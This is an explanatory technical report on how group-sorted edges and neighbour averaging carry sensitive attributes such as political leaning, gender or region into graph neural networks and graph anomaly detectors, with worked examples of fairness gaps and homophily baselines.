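# How graph connections carry demographic bias into graph neural networks and graph anomaly detection

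## Graphs, sensitive attributes and the detection of anomalous nodes

Graph anomaly detection uses machine learning to find members of a network whose behaviour departs from the normal pattern, such as fraudsters among borrowers or spammers among reviewers. For example, a social media platform might want to find accounts that spread misinformation. It has each account's posts and records of who follows whom or who writes in the same forums. A detector uses both to give every account a suspicion score, and staff investigate or suspend the accounts with the highest scores.

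*Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection* (Neo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces two datasets that match this case. The first covers 9,892 Reddit users and connects any two who posted in the same political forum within 24 hours. The second covers 47,712 Twitter users and the follower relations among them. In both, an account counts as anomalous if it shared more links to misinformation sites than to real news sites. The researchers also recorded whether each account linked more often to right-leaning or to left-leaning outlets. Political leaning and the anomaly label are strongly correlated (0.80 on Reddit and 0.90 on Twitter), so a model could rank accounts quite well just by guessing their politics.

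A person's contacts may reveal which group the person belongs to. Someone who writes mostly in partisan forums will have mostly partisans as neighbours, so a model that describes people partly through their neighbours can pick up political leaning even if nobody supplies it. Neo and colleagues removed the political leaning column from the Reddit data and reran four detectors. Almost nothing changed for three of them. The most accurate of the four caught misinformation spreaders at very different rates in the two political camps, with a difference of 0.472 before the deletion and 0.471 after it. The difference fell from 0.177 to 0.035 for the fourth detector, but that detector ranked accounts worse than chance. The test does not isolate the effect of contacts, because the words of a post also reveal the writer's politics. It does show that a platform cannot rely on deleting the column to remove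 the bias.

### Nodes, edges and features

A graph consists of nodes, here the accounts, and edges that each join two nodes. Whoever builds the graph chooses what an edge means. *GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) collects ten real datasets for anomaly detection, in which edges represent friendships, payments, loan guarantees, joint work on crowdsourced tasks or the use of the same hashtag.

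For n nodes, the adjacency matrix A is an n-by-n table with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The matrix is symmetric for friendships but not for Twitter follows, since one account can follow another without being followed back. The node features form a second table, X, with one row per node and one column per measured property. In the Reddit data, X has 385 columns, nearly all of which hold a numerical encoding of the user's posts, averaged over all of them. The degree of a node is its number of edges. The average degree is 122.5 in the Reddit graph and 9.8 in the Twitter graph, so the same method can average over very different numbers of neighbors.

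### One step of graph convolution

A graph neural network is a model that computes a description of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Practitioners call the combining step aggregation, or message passing. The most common version is the graph convolution that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced:

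H′ = σ(Â H W)

H is the table of current node descriptions, which starts as X. W is a table of weights that the model learns in training and uses for every node. σ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The graph enters the formula only through Â, the normalised adjacency matrix.

Building Â takes two steps. The first adds a self-loop, an edge from a node to itself, to every node, so that the node's own features are included along with its neighbours'. This changes A to A + I, where I is the identity matrix. The second divides each entry by √(dᵢ dⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the degrees of the two nodes, counting self-loops. Without this division, nodes with many edges would accumulate very large values. Kipf and Welling chose this order because an earlier form, which added the node's own features after normalising, could make a network numerically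 unstable when repeated over several layers.

A graph of four accounts is small enough to do the sum by hand. Account 3 has edges to accounts 1, 2 and 4, and accounts 1 and 2 also share an edge. Each account has one feature, the number of links it posts per day.

| Account | Links per day | Neighbours | Degree | Degree with self-loop | After one step (W = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.73 |
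| 2 | 4 | 1, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 6 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 4 | 6.77 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7.12 |

The new value for account 3 is a weighted sum over itself and its three neighbours. Account 1 contributes 2/√(4×3) = 0.58, account 2 contributes 4/√(4×3) = 1.15, account 3 contributes 6/√(4×4) = 1.50, and account 4 contributes 10/√(4×2) = 3.54. The total is 6.77. With a learned weight of 0.5 instead of 1, the result would be 3.38. The step is roughly an average, though the coefficients do not add up to exactly one.

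Accounts 1 and 2 started with different values, 2 and 4, but finished with the same one because the step combines the values of accounts 1, 2 and 3 with the same coefficients for both. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) explain in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* that, in general, the step amounts to one move towards minimising the differences between neighbours. They measure the total difference by dividing each node's value by the square root of its degree, including the self-loop, and adding up the squared differences across all edges. In the four-account graph, a single step reduces that total from 21.8 to 5.7.

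After two rounds of this step, account 4's description includes information from accounts 1 and 2, which it has no edge to, by way of account 3. Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that after k rounds, a node's description includes information from every node within k edges. This happens whatever the feature measures. If members of one group tend to score higher on it and mostly have each other for neighbours, the same calculation makes their descriptions more alike.

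### What a detector receives and returns

A graph anomaly detector takes in the adjacency matrix and the feature table and gives each node an outlier score. In *BOND*, a benchmark of 14 such methods, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2022) define the task as learning this scoring function, after which the user picks a number k and treats the k highest-scoring nodes as outliers. Ideally, every abnormal node should score higher than every normal one, according to *Deep Graph Anomaly Detection* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2024).

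Most outliers in the benchmarks are of two kinds. A structural outlier belongs to an unusually dense cluster, such as a set of bot accounts that all retweet the same message. A contextual outlier has features very different from those of its neighbours, such as a compromised device on an office network. Qiao and colleagues point out that a node can be abnormal in one context and normal in another, so whether a person on a platform looks anomalous depends partly on the people around them. Liu and colleagues add that real anomalies may fit neither definition, or mix the two, which makes them harder to find than the artificial ones that researchers often plant in test graphs.

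Most detectors train without labelled examples. Anomalies are rare, and many kinds remain unknown until they occur, so past cases may not cover new ones. Offenders also disguise themselves by copying the features and connections of ordinary users. Liu and colleagues observe that what counts as an outlier varies between applications, and that experts in a field can struggle to agree on a definition. Unsupervised detectors therefore learn what is typical and score departures from it. Many compress each node's data, rebuild it and use the reconstruction error as the score, on the assumption that a model rebuilds unusual nodes badly.

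The other family is supervised fraud classification, in which an investigator has already marked some nodes as normal or anomalous and the model learns to classify the rest. Tang and colleagues compared 29 models in this setting, both with labels for 40 to 70 percent of all nodes and with only 100 labels, 20 of them for anomalies. The best results came from ensembles of decision trees, without any neural network, trained on features that the researchers had first averaged over each node's neighbours. So the neighbours' features are useful on their own, and any group information in the averages would reach a tree model just as it reaches a graph neural network.

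Developers can use labels during training to check whether a supervised model catches wrongdoers equally well in each group, but an unsupervised model has no labels for this check. For this reason, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Fairness in Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection through Disentanglement* that fairness methods built for labelled data are hard to apply to unsupervised detection. According to *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025), designers of detectors have mostly pursued accuracy and neglected bias in the scores, particularly where sensitive attributes correlate with the structure of the graph.

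Anomalies are also rarer in practice than in most tests. They make up 1.3 to 21.8 percent of the nodes in the ten datasets of Tang and colleagues. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GAD in the Wild*, consider such shares unrealistically high. When they reduced the share to 0.1 percent, detectors often found no anomalies.

### Measuring group differences on one hundred accounts

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic that a decision should not depend on, such as gender, age, ethnicity or political leaning. Most studies reduce it to two values, with s = 0 for one group and s = 1 for the other. The example below uses an invented platform with 100 accounts, 50 in each group, and a detector that flags 26 accounts. Twenty percent of the accounts are anomalous, a high share chosen to keep the numbers round.

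| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| True anomalies | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| True anomalies flagged | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Normal accounts | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Normal accounts flagged | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| All accounts flagged | 12 | 14 | 26 |

Suppose these accounts have 400 edges, of which 320 join two members of the same group and 300 join two accounts with the same true label (both normal or both anomalous). Sensitive homophily, written h, is the share of edges within a group, here 320/400 = 0.80. Label homophily is the share of edges between accounts with the same label, here 300/400 = 0.75. *FMP* (2022), a preprint on fair message passing, defines both measures this way. The value of h ranges from 0, when every edge crosses between groups, to 1, when every edge stays inside a group. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, describes a graph with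 h = 1 as highly biased.

The two figures are similar, but the values expected by chance differ. With two groups of equal size, random edges would give an h of about 0.5, so 0.80 reflects strong sorting. With 20 anomalies among 100 accounts, random edges would give a label homophily of about 0.68, because most pairs consist of two normal accounts, so 0.75 is only slightly above chance.

*Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports a gender homophily of 0.81 and a label homophily of 0.59 for the German credit graph, a standard test set of 1,000 borrowers. Since 30 percent of those borrowers have bad credit, random edges would give a label homophily of about 0.58. The edges therefore carry a lot of information about gender and almost none about credit, though researchers constructed them by joining similar records. Networks of actual relationships can be at least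 as strongly sorted by demographic group. *A Deep Latent Factor Graph Clustering with Fairness-Utility Trade-off Perspective* (2025) lists a homophily of 0.92 by country for users of the music service LastFM and 0.88 by ethnicity for DrugNet, a social network of drug users.

Three gaps measure how differently a detector treats the groups. In the formulas, ŷ = 1 means the detector flags the account, y = 1 means the account is anomalous, and P is a share of accounts.

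- The demographic parity gap is |P(ŷ=1 | s=0) − P(ŷ=1 | s=1)|, the difference in the share of accounts flagged. Here it is |12/50 − 14/50| = 0.04.
- The equal opportunity gap is |P(ŷ=1 | s=0, y=1) − P(ŷ=1 | s=1, y=1)|, the difference in the share of true anomalies caught. Here it is |8/10 − 6/10| = 0.20.
- The false-positive-rate gap is |P(ŷ=1 | s=0, y=0) − P(ŷ=1 | s=1, y=0)|, the difference in the share of normal accounts wrongly flagged. Here it is |4/40 − 8/40| = 0.10.

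The detector is twice as likely to flag a normal account in group 1 as one in group 0, and it also misses more of group 1's real offenders. These differences largely cancel in the first number, which counts only flags, so by that measure the detector looks nearly even-handed. Which gap should take priority depends on whom each error harms, a question that needs its own discussion.

Published gaps need careful reading. All three formulas take absolute values, so a gap of 0.20 does not show which group fared worse. The gaps also change with the number of accounts the user decides to flag, and they are unstable when anomalies are few. With ten anomalies per group, catching one more raises that group's rate by ten percentage points, and one of the graphs in *BOND* has only 5 outliers among 13,533 nodes. A detector that catches no anomalies has an equal opportunity gap of exactly zero, even though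 it is useless. In much of the wider literature on fair graph networks, a positive prediction is favourable. *FairGSE* (2025), for instance, treats the share of positive predictions as an acceptance rate. In anomaly detection a positive prediction counts against the person, so the group with the higher share is under more suspicion.

Papers also name these measures inconsistently. Neo and colleagues call the difference in the share of anomalies caught "Equality of Odds", or EOO, while Chang and colleagues call the same formula "Equal Opportunity". Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, introduce one of their measures as "Equal Odds" and then discuss its results as "Equal Opportunity". In general fairness research, equalised odds is stricter, requiring equal false-positive rates as well as equal true-positive rates. In this report,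 "equal opportunity gap" always means the difference in the share of true anomalies caught, whatever a paper calls it. Papers variously label the demographic parity gap SP, DP, ΔSP or ΔDP.

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of accuracy when anomalies are rare. If one account in a hundred is anomalous, a detector that flags nobody is right about 99 percent of accounts. The usual measure is AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal node, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose the detector in the example gives the 26 flagged accounts the same high score and the others the same low score. Pairing each of the 20 anomalies with each of the 80 normal accounts gives 1,600 pairs. The anomaly scores higher in 14 × 68 = 952 of them and ties in 576, so the AUC-ROC is (952 + 288)/1,600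 = 0.775.

AUC-ROC does not account for groups, and it can be high even when a detector's top ranks are useless. Tang and colleagues describe a model that ranks 1,000 nodes and places the 10 anomalies in positions 11 to 20. The AUC-ROC is 0.99, yet an investigator who checks the ten highest-scoring accounts finds only innocent people.

### From an edge to a flag

Group membership can influence a suspicion score at four stages: when edges form, when the model averages features along them, when the detector computes scores from the result, and when the platform flags people. Chang and colleagues describe how bias enters the first two. Other features already reflect the sensitive attribute, as when a person's location correlates with religion or ethnicity. People with similar features are more likely to form connections, so the edges also reflect the attribute. Aggregation over neighbours from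 the same group may then strengthen the features typical of that group. This last claim is the most contested. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues cite some studies in which the graph's structure amplifies bias and others in which it reduces it, and they consider reconciling these findings an open problem.

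## How group membership shapes which edges exist

Two accounts can share an edge because their owners like each other or went to the same school, because a mutual friend introduced them, because the platform suggested the connection, or because a researcher judged their records similar. Any of these processes can make edges correlate with a sensitive attribute, and a graph rarely records which one produced a given edge. Even the overall share of same-group edges is hard to interpret, because many such edges would exist if edges formed without regard to group.

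### How many same-group edges chance produces

Suppose one group makes up a share c of the nodes, the other makes up 1 − c, and every edge joins two nodes at random. Both ends fall in the first group with probability c² and in the second with probability (1 − c)². The expected sensitive homophily is therefore c² + (1 − c)².

With two equal groups, this gives 0.5. With a minority of 13 percent, it gives 0.13² + 0.87² = 0.017 + 0.757 = 0.774. About 77 percent of edges then stay inside a group even though nobody prefers their own, and nearly all of those edges join two majority members. Only 13 percent of a typical minority member's contacts are also in the minority.

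*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of sociological research on who associates with whom, calls this level baseline homophily and any excess over it inbreeding homophily. *An Economic Model of Friendship* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2009) measures the excess with an index James Coleman proposed in 1958, (H − w)/(1 − w), where H is the share of a group's friendships that stay within the group and w is the group's share of the population. The index is 0 at chance, 1 when members befriend only each other, and negative when they befriend outsiders more than chance predicts.

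The same correction works for a whole graph, with h in place of H and the value of h expected by chance in place of w. Suppose everyone has the same number of friends and the 13 percent minority finds half of its friends in its own group. Then h is 0.87, only ten points above chance, but the index is (0.87 − 0.774)/(1 − 0.774) = 0.43, which means the graph is 43 percent of the way from random mixing to complete separation.

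The share of same-group edges expected by chance also depends on how many connections each group's members have. Currarini and colleagues found that members of small minorities in US high schools had roughly six friends each, while members of very large majorities had more than eight. If members of the 13 percent minority have six friends each and members of the majority have eight, the minority accounts for only 10 percent of edge ends, and random mixing gives 82 percent same-group edges, compared with 77 percent if everyone had the same number of friends. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) generated artificial networks with a known tendency towards in-group links and found that measured homophily depended on group sizes and members' numbers of connections as well as on that tendency.

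### Preference and opportunity

Friends are often much more alike than chance would produce, and in the United States the gap is largest for race. McPherson and colleagues cite a national survey in which only 8 percent of adults with at least two confidants named one of another race, less than one seventh of what random choice would produce. Among schoolchildren in the studies they review, cross-race friendships occurred at two thirds of the chance rate in third grade and at one tenth of it by middle school.

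People pick friends from their classrooms, workplaces, clubs and streets, which are often segregated already, so these figures do not show that people prefer friends of their own race. One study in the review found that 34 percent of US workplaces were all white. In another, the average man's membership in a voluntary association connected him to 37 people, of whom 8 were women, and the average woman's connected her to 29 people, of whom 4 were men. Someone who befriended fellow members at random would still end up with mostly same-sex friends. Attributes are also correlated, so if ethnic groups differ in income and occupation, sorting by either one will sort people by ethnicity too.

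McPherson and colleagues report that such structural forces routinely prove powerful when researchers compare them directly with personal choice. Adults also tend to associate with people of similar political orientation, the sensitive attribute in the Reddit and Twitter data, but the review leaves open whether politics itself or characteristics correlated with it draw them together.

Currarini and colleagues tried to separate the two causes with friendship lists from 84 US high schools. In one school, 51 percent of students were white and 38 percent were black. Both groups made 85 percent of their friendships within their own race, which gives index values of 0.69 for white students and 0.76 for black students. In the researchers' model, students meet one another over time and stop searching when another friend is no longer worth the effort. They may value same-race friends more, which is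 preference, and they may also meet same-race students more often than the school's racial makeup would predict, which is opportunity.

Friendship patterns in the schools point to both causes. If students met at random, they would all draw friends from the same pool. The groups' shares of that pool add up to one, as do their shares of the school, so if one group exceeds its share, another must fall short. Random meetings therefore cannot make every group favour itself, whatever students prefer. In the schools, nearly every group did, apart from some very small ones, which points to biased meetings. If students were indifferent to race, they would all stop at the same number of friends. Students in larger groups had more friends on average, which points to preference. A follow-up by the same economists, *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks* (2009), estimated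 both biases and found both significant.

The inference relies on the model's assumption that students accept everyone they meet, so preference affects only how long they search. If students could turn people away, preference alone could segregate every group even when meetings were random. Currarini and colleagues acknowledge that other models fit the same data. A simulation in *Preference or opportunity?* (2009) gives some independent support for the role of preference. When simulated pupils had no ethnic preference, no segregation appeared at any minority size, but it did appear once the researchers added a preference for same-ethnicity friends.

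Group membership also affects which friendships end. Studies that followed schoolchildren found that cross-race and cross-sex friendships ended more often than same-race and same-sex ones. A graph of friendships at one moment therefore misses some earlier cross-group friendships.

### Friends of friends and popular accounts

Many people meet through mutual friends, which Currarini and colleagues list as a possible source of biased meetings. If two groups are the same size and 80 percent of each person's friends belong to that person's own group, a friend of a friend shares that person's group with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For someone met at random, the probability would be 0.5.

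That is still below the original 80 percent, so introductions strengthen the sorting only in combination with preference. Someone who is four times as likely to befriend a same-group person as an other-group person would have 80 percent same-group friends if they chose from a balanced pool. If they chose from the 68 percent pool, the share would be 2.72/(2.72 + 0.32), or 89 percent.

Children are also more likely to complete some of these triangles than others. If Ann likes Ben and Ben likes Carl, Ann can resolve this by befriending Carl or by dropping Ben. McPherson and colleagues review research which found that most young people would rather drop a same-sex friend than complete the triangle with a cross-sex one.

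New members of a network often connect to accounts that already have many connections. If most of these popular accounts belong to the majority, newcomers from both groups will attach to them, which makes majority members' contacts more uniform and minority members' contacts more mixed. A minority that links mainly within itself avoids this mixing but may become less visible. *Stronger together?* (2024) reports that, in simulated networks, more in-group linking lowers a minority's visibility when the minority makes up less than 25 percent of the network. Measuring only the change in h would miss this loss of visibility.

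### Recommended and generated edges

Platforms also add edges by suggesting people to follow. A recommender typically learns from existing edges to predict missing ones, so it scores same-group pairs higher where same-group edges are common. *Fair Wire* (Kose and Shen, 2024) gives the example of a social network with dense ties within an ethnic group, where such a system recommends members of that group to one another more often. If users accept the suggestions, the new edges become training data for the next version of the recommender.

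Their mathematical analysis links this effect to the chance baseline. They derive an upper limit on the gap between the edge probabilities a model predicts for same-group and different-group pairs. Part of that limit disappears when each group's ratio of internal to external edges equals the ratio of its size to that of the rest of the population, which is 0.13/0.87, or about 0.15, for a 13 percent minority.

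Organisations may also publish an artificial graph in place of a real one, for privacy or because the real one is too large to share. Kose and Shen trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic graphs, on each of four networks and generated ten graphs per network. They then trained link predictors on the original and the generated graphs and tested all of them on the same real edges. The gap in predicted probability between same-group and different-group pairs widened every time:

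| Network | Gap after training on the original graph (points) | Gap after training on generated graphs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27.71 | 35.72 |
| Citeseer | 29.05 | 37.56 |
| Amazon Photo | 32.58 | 33.49 |
| Amazon Computer | 22.90 | 23.56 |

The increase is large for Cora and Citeseer, two networks of scientific papers, and small for the two networks of Amazon products. None of the four is a network of people.

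Evidence from graphs of people is less clear. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*, also state that diffusion models inherit and can amplify same-group linking. But in their own tests, a standard graph network had demographic parity gaps of 7.24, 2.83 and 3.74 points on the NBA, Pokec-n and Pokec-z graphs, and slightly smaller gaps of 6.68, 2.31 and 2.47 points when an ordinary diffusion model supplied the graph. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The results are also hard to compare with Kose and Shen's, because Kose and Shen predicted edges while Wang and colleagues predicted a property of each node. It is plausible that generated social graphs exaggerate same-group linking, but these experiments do not establish it.

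### Sorting in the standard datasets

Researchers who study fair graph networks reuse a small set of graphs. Pokec is a Slovak social network, and its two common samples, Pokec-n and Pokec-z, use the user's region as the sensitive attribute. The NBA graph connects about 400 basketball players through their Twitter connections, and its sensitive attribute is nationality (US or overseas). *FMP* reports the sensitive homophily of all three graphs. The table lists these values alongside the 0.81 for gender in the German credit graph.

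Calculating the chance level requires the group shares, but the formula can also be solved for those shares. The last column gives the minority share at which random mixing between equally active groups would produce the measured figure.

| Graph | Sensitive attribute | Edge | h | Minority share that gives this h by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | Region | Social network tie | 0.953 | 2.4% |
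| Pokec-z | Region | Social network tie | 0.951 | 2.5% |
| NBA | Nationality | Twitter connection | 0.724 | 17% |
| German credit | Gender | Similar records | 0.81 | 11% |

Unless one region holds almost all the users, the Pokec figures reflect strong sorting. Geography is a likely cause, since people tend to befriend those who live nearby, so the high figure need not reflect dislike of the other region. The NBA figure is more ambiguous. If a quarter of the players came from overseas, chance alone would give an h of 0.625, and the index would be only 0.26. If women made up three in ten of the German borrowers, chance would give an h of 0.58, and the index would be 0.55. The NBA and German graphs have fairly similar h values, but under these assumptions the German graph has about twice as much excess sorting.

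Wang and colleagues use a measure that corrects for group size. They divide the probability that a same-group pair has an edge by the probability that a different-group pair has one, so a value of 1 means that both kinds of pair are equally likely to be connected. An h of 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of 19 when the groups are equal in size, but only 5.6 when the minority is 13 percent. Their paper gives gender as the attribute for the Pokec graphs, while *FMP* gives region, so readers cannot combine the two papers' results for these graphs.

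### Edges that researchers draw

Pokec users chose their connections from among the people they met, but researchers built the German, Credit and Bail graphs from tables of individuals by linking people with similar records. According to *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection*, German edges reflect similar credit accounts, Credit edges reflect similar payment behaviour, and Bail edges reflect similar criminal records and demographics.

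Edges built by this rule contain no information about who knows whom, because the researcher computed them from existing columns. Any column that correlates with gender makes two people of the same gender look more alike, so edges follow gender even if the rule leaves out the gender column. The Bail rule uses demographics, so it may include race directly. Neighbours are also similar by design, which matters for detectors that look for nodes unlike their neighbours.

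Neo and colleagues report that the rules linked people at similarity thresholds of 80 percent for German, 70 percent for Credit and 60 percent for Bail, while the average similarity across edges is only 43 percent in their Reddit graph and 44 percent in their Twitter graph. They also compute a structural bias score, which measures how far apart the two groups' features are after spreading along edges for two steps. It is 0.0104 for German, 0.0045 for Credit and 0.0011 for Bail, against 0.0005 for Reddit and 0.0006 for Twitter. Neo and colleagues attribute the lower scores for Reddit and Twitter to real users connecting with people whose properties are quite different. But the score also depends on the features, so it does not isolate the effect of the edge rule.

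Neo and colleagues classify the Reddit graph as real, but its edges also come from a rule. They linked users who posted in the same political forum within 24 hours, across 110 forums, reasoning that such users probably saw each other's posts or share interests. If 50 people post in a forum on one day, the rule creates 1,225 edges among them. Frequent posters therefore get many edges even if nobody replies to them or pays attention to them.

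How far this rule sorts users by politics depends on the forums. A forum for supporters of one party produces almost only same-side edges, while a forum where opponents argue produces many edges between the two sides, because the rule links users who argue just as it links users who agree. A longer time window would also link more people who never read each other. On Twitter, an edge means that one user followed another, which is closer to a personal choice, though recommendations may have prompted it. In both cases the researchers kept only the largest connected part of the graph, which removed users with no path to the rest.

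### A formula for edges that follow a group

To control how strongly edges follow an attribute, researchers generate artificial graphs. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* uses this rule for the probability of an edge between nodes n and m:

P(edge) = σ(cos(zₙ, zₘ) + a · 1[sₙ = sₘ])

The list z contains 50 random numbers that represent a node's hidden traits, and the cosine measures how similar two nodes' traits are, from −1 to 1. The bracket equals 1 if the two nodes belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability.

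The term a is a bonus for sharing a group, and it multiplies the odds of an edge by eᵃ whatever the two nodes' traits. For two nodes with unrelated traits, the cosine is about 0 and the probability of an edge is 0.5 without the bonus. With a = 1 it rises to 0.73, and with a = 2 to 0.88. A preference for one's own group and a segregated school would both appear as a larger a, so the formula can't distinguish between them. Edges can also follow the group when a is zero, if traits differ between groups. This matches how researchers built the German, Credit and Bail graphs.

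The paper sets a to 0.01, which raises the probability for unrelated nodes only from 0.5 to 0.5025. With 40 percent of nodes in one group, as in this dataset, h rises from a chance level of 0.520 to about 0.521. By comparison, cosines between random lists of 50 numbers typically differ from zero by about 0.14, so small differences in traits matter far more than group membership.

Even a very large a could not reproduce the sorting in Pokec with this formula, because nodes in different groups would still share an edge about half the time, which limits h to about 0.68. Subtracting a constant inside the sigmoid would remove this limit by making all edges rarer. In a sparse graph with the same 40/60 split, an h of 0.95 would then require an a of about 2.9, nearly 300 times the paper's value. The published formula seems to lack such a step, since it would link about half of the 1,999,000 possible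 pairs among the dataset's 2,000 nodes, but the dataset has 5,090 edges.

Group membership affects this dataset's features much more directly, because the researchers add the same fixed vector to the features of every member of one group. A method that narrows the gap between groups on this graph has therefore dealt mainly with bias in the features, and its result is weak evidence of how it would perform on graphs whose edges are strongly sorted by group.

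## How averaging over neighbours carries and strengthens group information

The artificial graph at the end of the previous section had large group differences in its features and almost none in its edges. Most real graphs have some of both, and the two combine when a graph network averages over a node's neighbours. Averaging pulls the typical values of the two groups closer together, because most people have some neighbours from the other group. It also cancels much of the random variation between individuals. Group membership becomes easier to recognise if this variation shrinks by more than the difference between the groups does.

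### The gap between groups and the noise around it

A simple model has two equal-sized groups of accounts and a single feature, such as the number of links an account posts per day. After rescaling, the feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the group means lie d standard deviations apart, at +d/2 and −d/2. Each account has k neighbours, and a share h of them belong to its own group. One round of averaging replaces each account's value with the mean of its neighbours' values.

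For an account in the upper group, the expected result is

h · (d/2) + (1 − h) · (−d/2) = (2h − 1) · d/2

For an account in the lower group it is the same number with the opposite sign, so the gap between the groups goes from d to (2h − 1)d. The mean of k independent values also varies less than a single value does, with a standard deviation of 1/√k. Dividing the gap by this noise gives the new separation:

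d′ = d · (2h − 1) · √k

The separation grows when k(2h − 1)² is greater than 1 and shrinks when it is less than 1. Because of the square, this also holds when h is below 0.5, where 2h − 1 is negative.

The best guess from this feature alone is the group with the nearer mean. This guess is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The table starts from d = 0.5, a modest difference that makes the guess right 60 percent of the time.

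| Same-group share h | Neighbours k | k(2h − 1)² | Size of separation after one round | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | – | – | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.4 | 1.26 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 25 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 0.5 | any | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.4 | 1.26 | 74% |

With h = 0.6, averaging obscures group membership unless each account has more than 25 neighbours. With h = 0.5, every account has the same mix of neighbours, so the average carries no group information. *BeMap* (Lin, 2023) uses this case as a remedy by sampling equal numbers of neighbours from each group.

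In the last row, nine in ten neighbours come from the other group, as on a dating site that mostly connects men with women. The group with the higher feature value then ends up with the lower average. A model can still identify the groups by learning a negative weight, so strong avoidance of one's own group reveals membership as well as strong preference for it does.

A second round with h = 0.9 and k = 10 multiplies the gap by 0.8 again, reducing it to 0.32. If the 100 neighbours of neighbours are all different people with independent values, the noise falls to 0.1. The separation is then 3.2, and the observer guesses correctly about 95 percent of the time. A detector that flagged every account above the midpoint of this feature would have a demographic parity gap of 0.20 with no averaging, 0.47 after one round and 0.89 after two.

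The effect of averaging depends on the number of neighbours as well as on h, the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its own group. At the Reddit graph's average degree of 122.5, averaging would start to increase the separation between two equal groups at h = 0.55, compared with h = 0.66 at the Twitter graph's average degree of 9.8.

### What real graphs change

The derivation assumes that neighbours' values are independent once their groups are known. But friends also resemble each other for other reasons, such as age or where they live, so averaging cancels less of their individual variation. If any two neighbours' values have a correlation of 0.1 within groups, ten neighbours reduce the noise only as much as about five independent ones would, and the observer's success in the example drops from 74 to 68 percent. The mix of groups among a person's neighbours also varies by chance,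 which changes the noise variance from 1/k to (1 + h(1 − h)d²)/k. This increases the variance by 2 percent in the example, but would increase it by 81 percent if the groups were three standard deviations apart.

Standard graph convolutions also include the node itself. Averaging over the node and its k neighbours with equal weights multiplies the separation by (1 + k(2h − 1))/√(k + 1). From the node's own value alone, the observer is right 60 percent of the time. With k = 10, this rises to 75 percent for h = 0.9 and 70 percent for h = 0.1. The gain is smaller for h = 0.1 because the node's own value partly cancels its neighbours'. For h = 0.5, accuracy falls to 53 percent, because averaging with a balanced set of neighbours partly hides the group information in the node's own value.

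Overlap between neighbourhoods matters more over two rounds of averaging. Even in a network without triangles, ten of the 100 two-step paths from a node go to a friend and straight back. The node's own value therefore has a weight of 0.1 in the result, while the other 90 people have 0.01 each. This raises the noise to 0.138, from the 0.1 it would be if all 100 paths ended at different people, and the observer's success rate falls from 95 to 88 percent. The rate falls further when some friends of friends are also direct friends. In a clique of 11 people, self-loops give every member the same average after one round, so a second round changes nothing.

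Over many rounds, the descriptions of all nodes in a connected graph become more alike, an effect called over-smoothing. After ten rounds with h = 0.9, the gap between the group means is 11 percent of its original size. But the gap can still grow relative to the differences within groups. If each node has ten edges that are random apart from the group preference, the gap shrinks by 20 percent per round, while differences within groups shrink by about 40 percent or more. The difference between groups is then the last to disappear, and a network that rescales its values can still detect it. In a graph with a deeper division, such as one between towns, that division lasts longest, and group information survives only to the extent that group membership follows it.

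Engineers often add or remove edges to reduce over-smoothing and over-squashing, the loss of information when messages from many distant nodes are compressed into one fixed-size description. Wang, Fesser and Weber (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Graph Learning via Fairness-Constrained Rewiring*, report that standard methods for doing this reinforce existing biases in the edges and improve accuracy but reduce fairness.

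### A condition for random graphs

*FMP*, the 2022 preprint on fair message passing, proves a more general version of the result, with groups of unequal size and any number of features. It measures bias as the mutual information between group and features, which is how much seeing a node's features reduces uncertainty about its group. With two equal groups, this ranges from 0, when the features give no information about the group, to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when they fully determine it.

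Mutual information has no simple formula here, so the preprint works with an upper bound:

I(s; X) ≤ −(1 − c) ln[(1 − c) + c · exp(−D₀₁)] − c ln[c + (1 − c) · exp(−D₁₀)]

Here c is the share of nodes in group 1. D₀₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from group 0's feature distribution to group 1's, which measures how badly group 1's distribution describes data from group 0. D₁₀ is the same in the other direction. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means d standard deviations apart, both divergences equal d²/2. In the worked example, the bound is 0.061 before averaging, 0.322 after one round and 0.687 after two rounds with independent neighbours.

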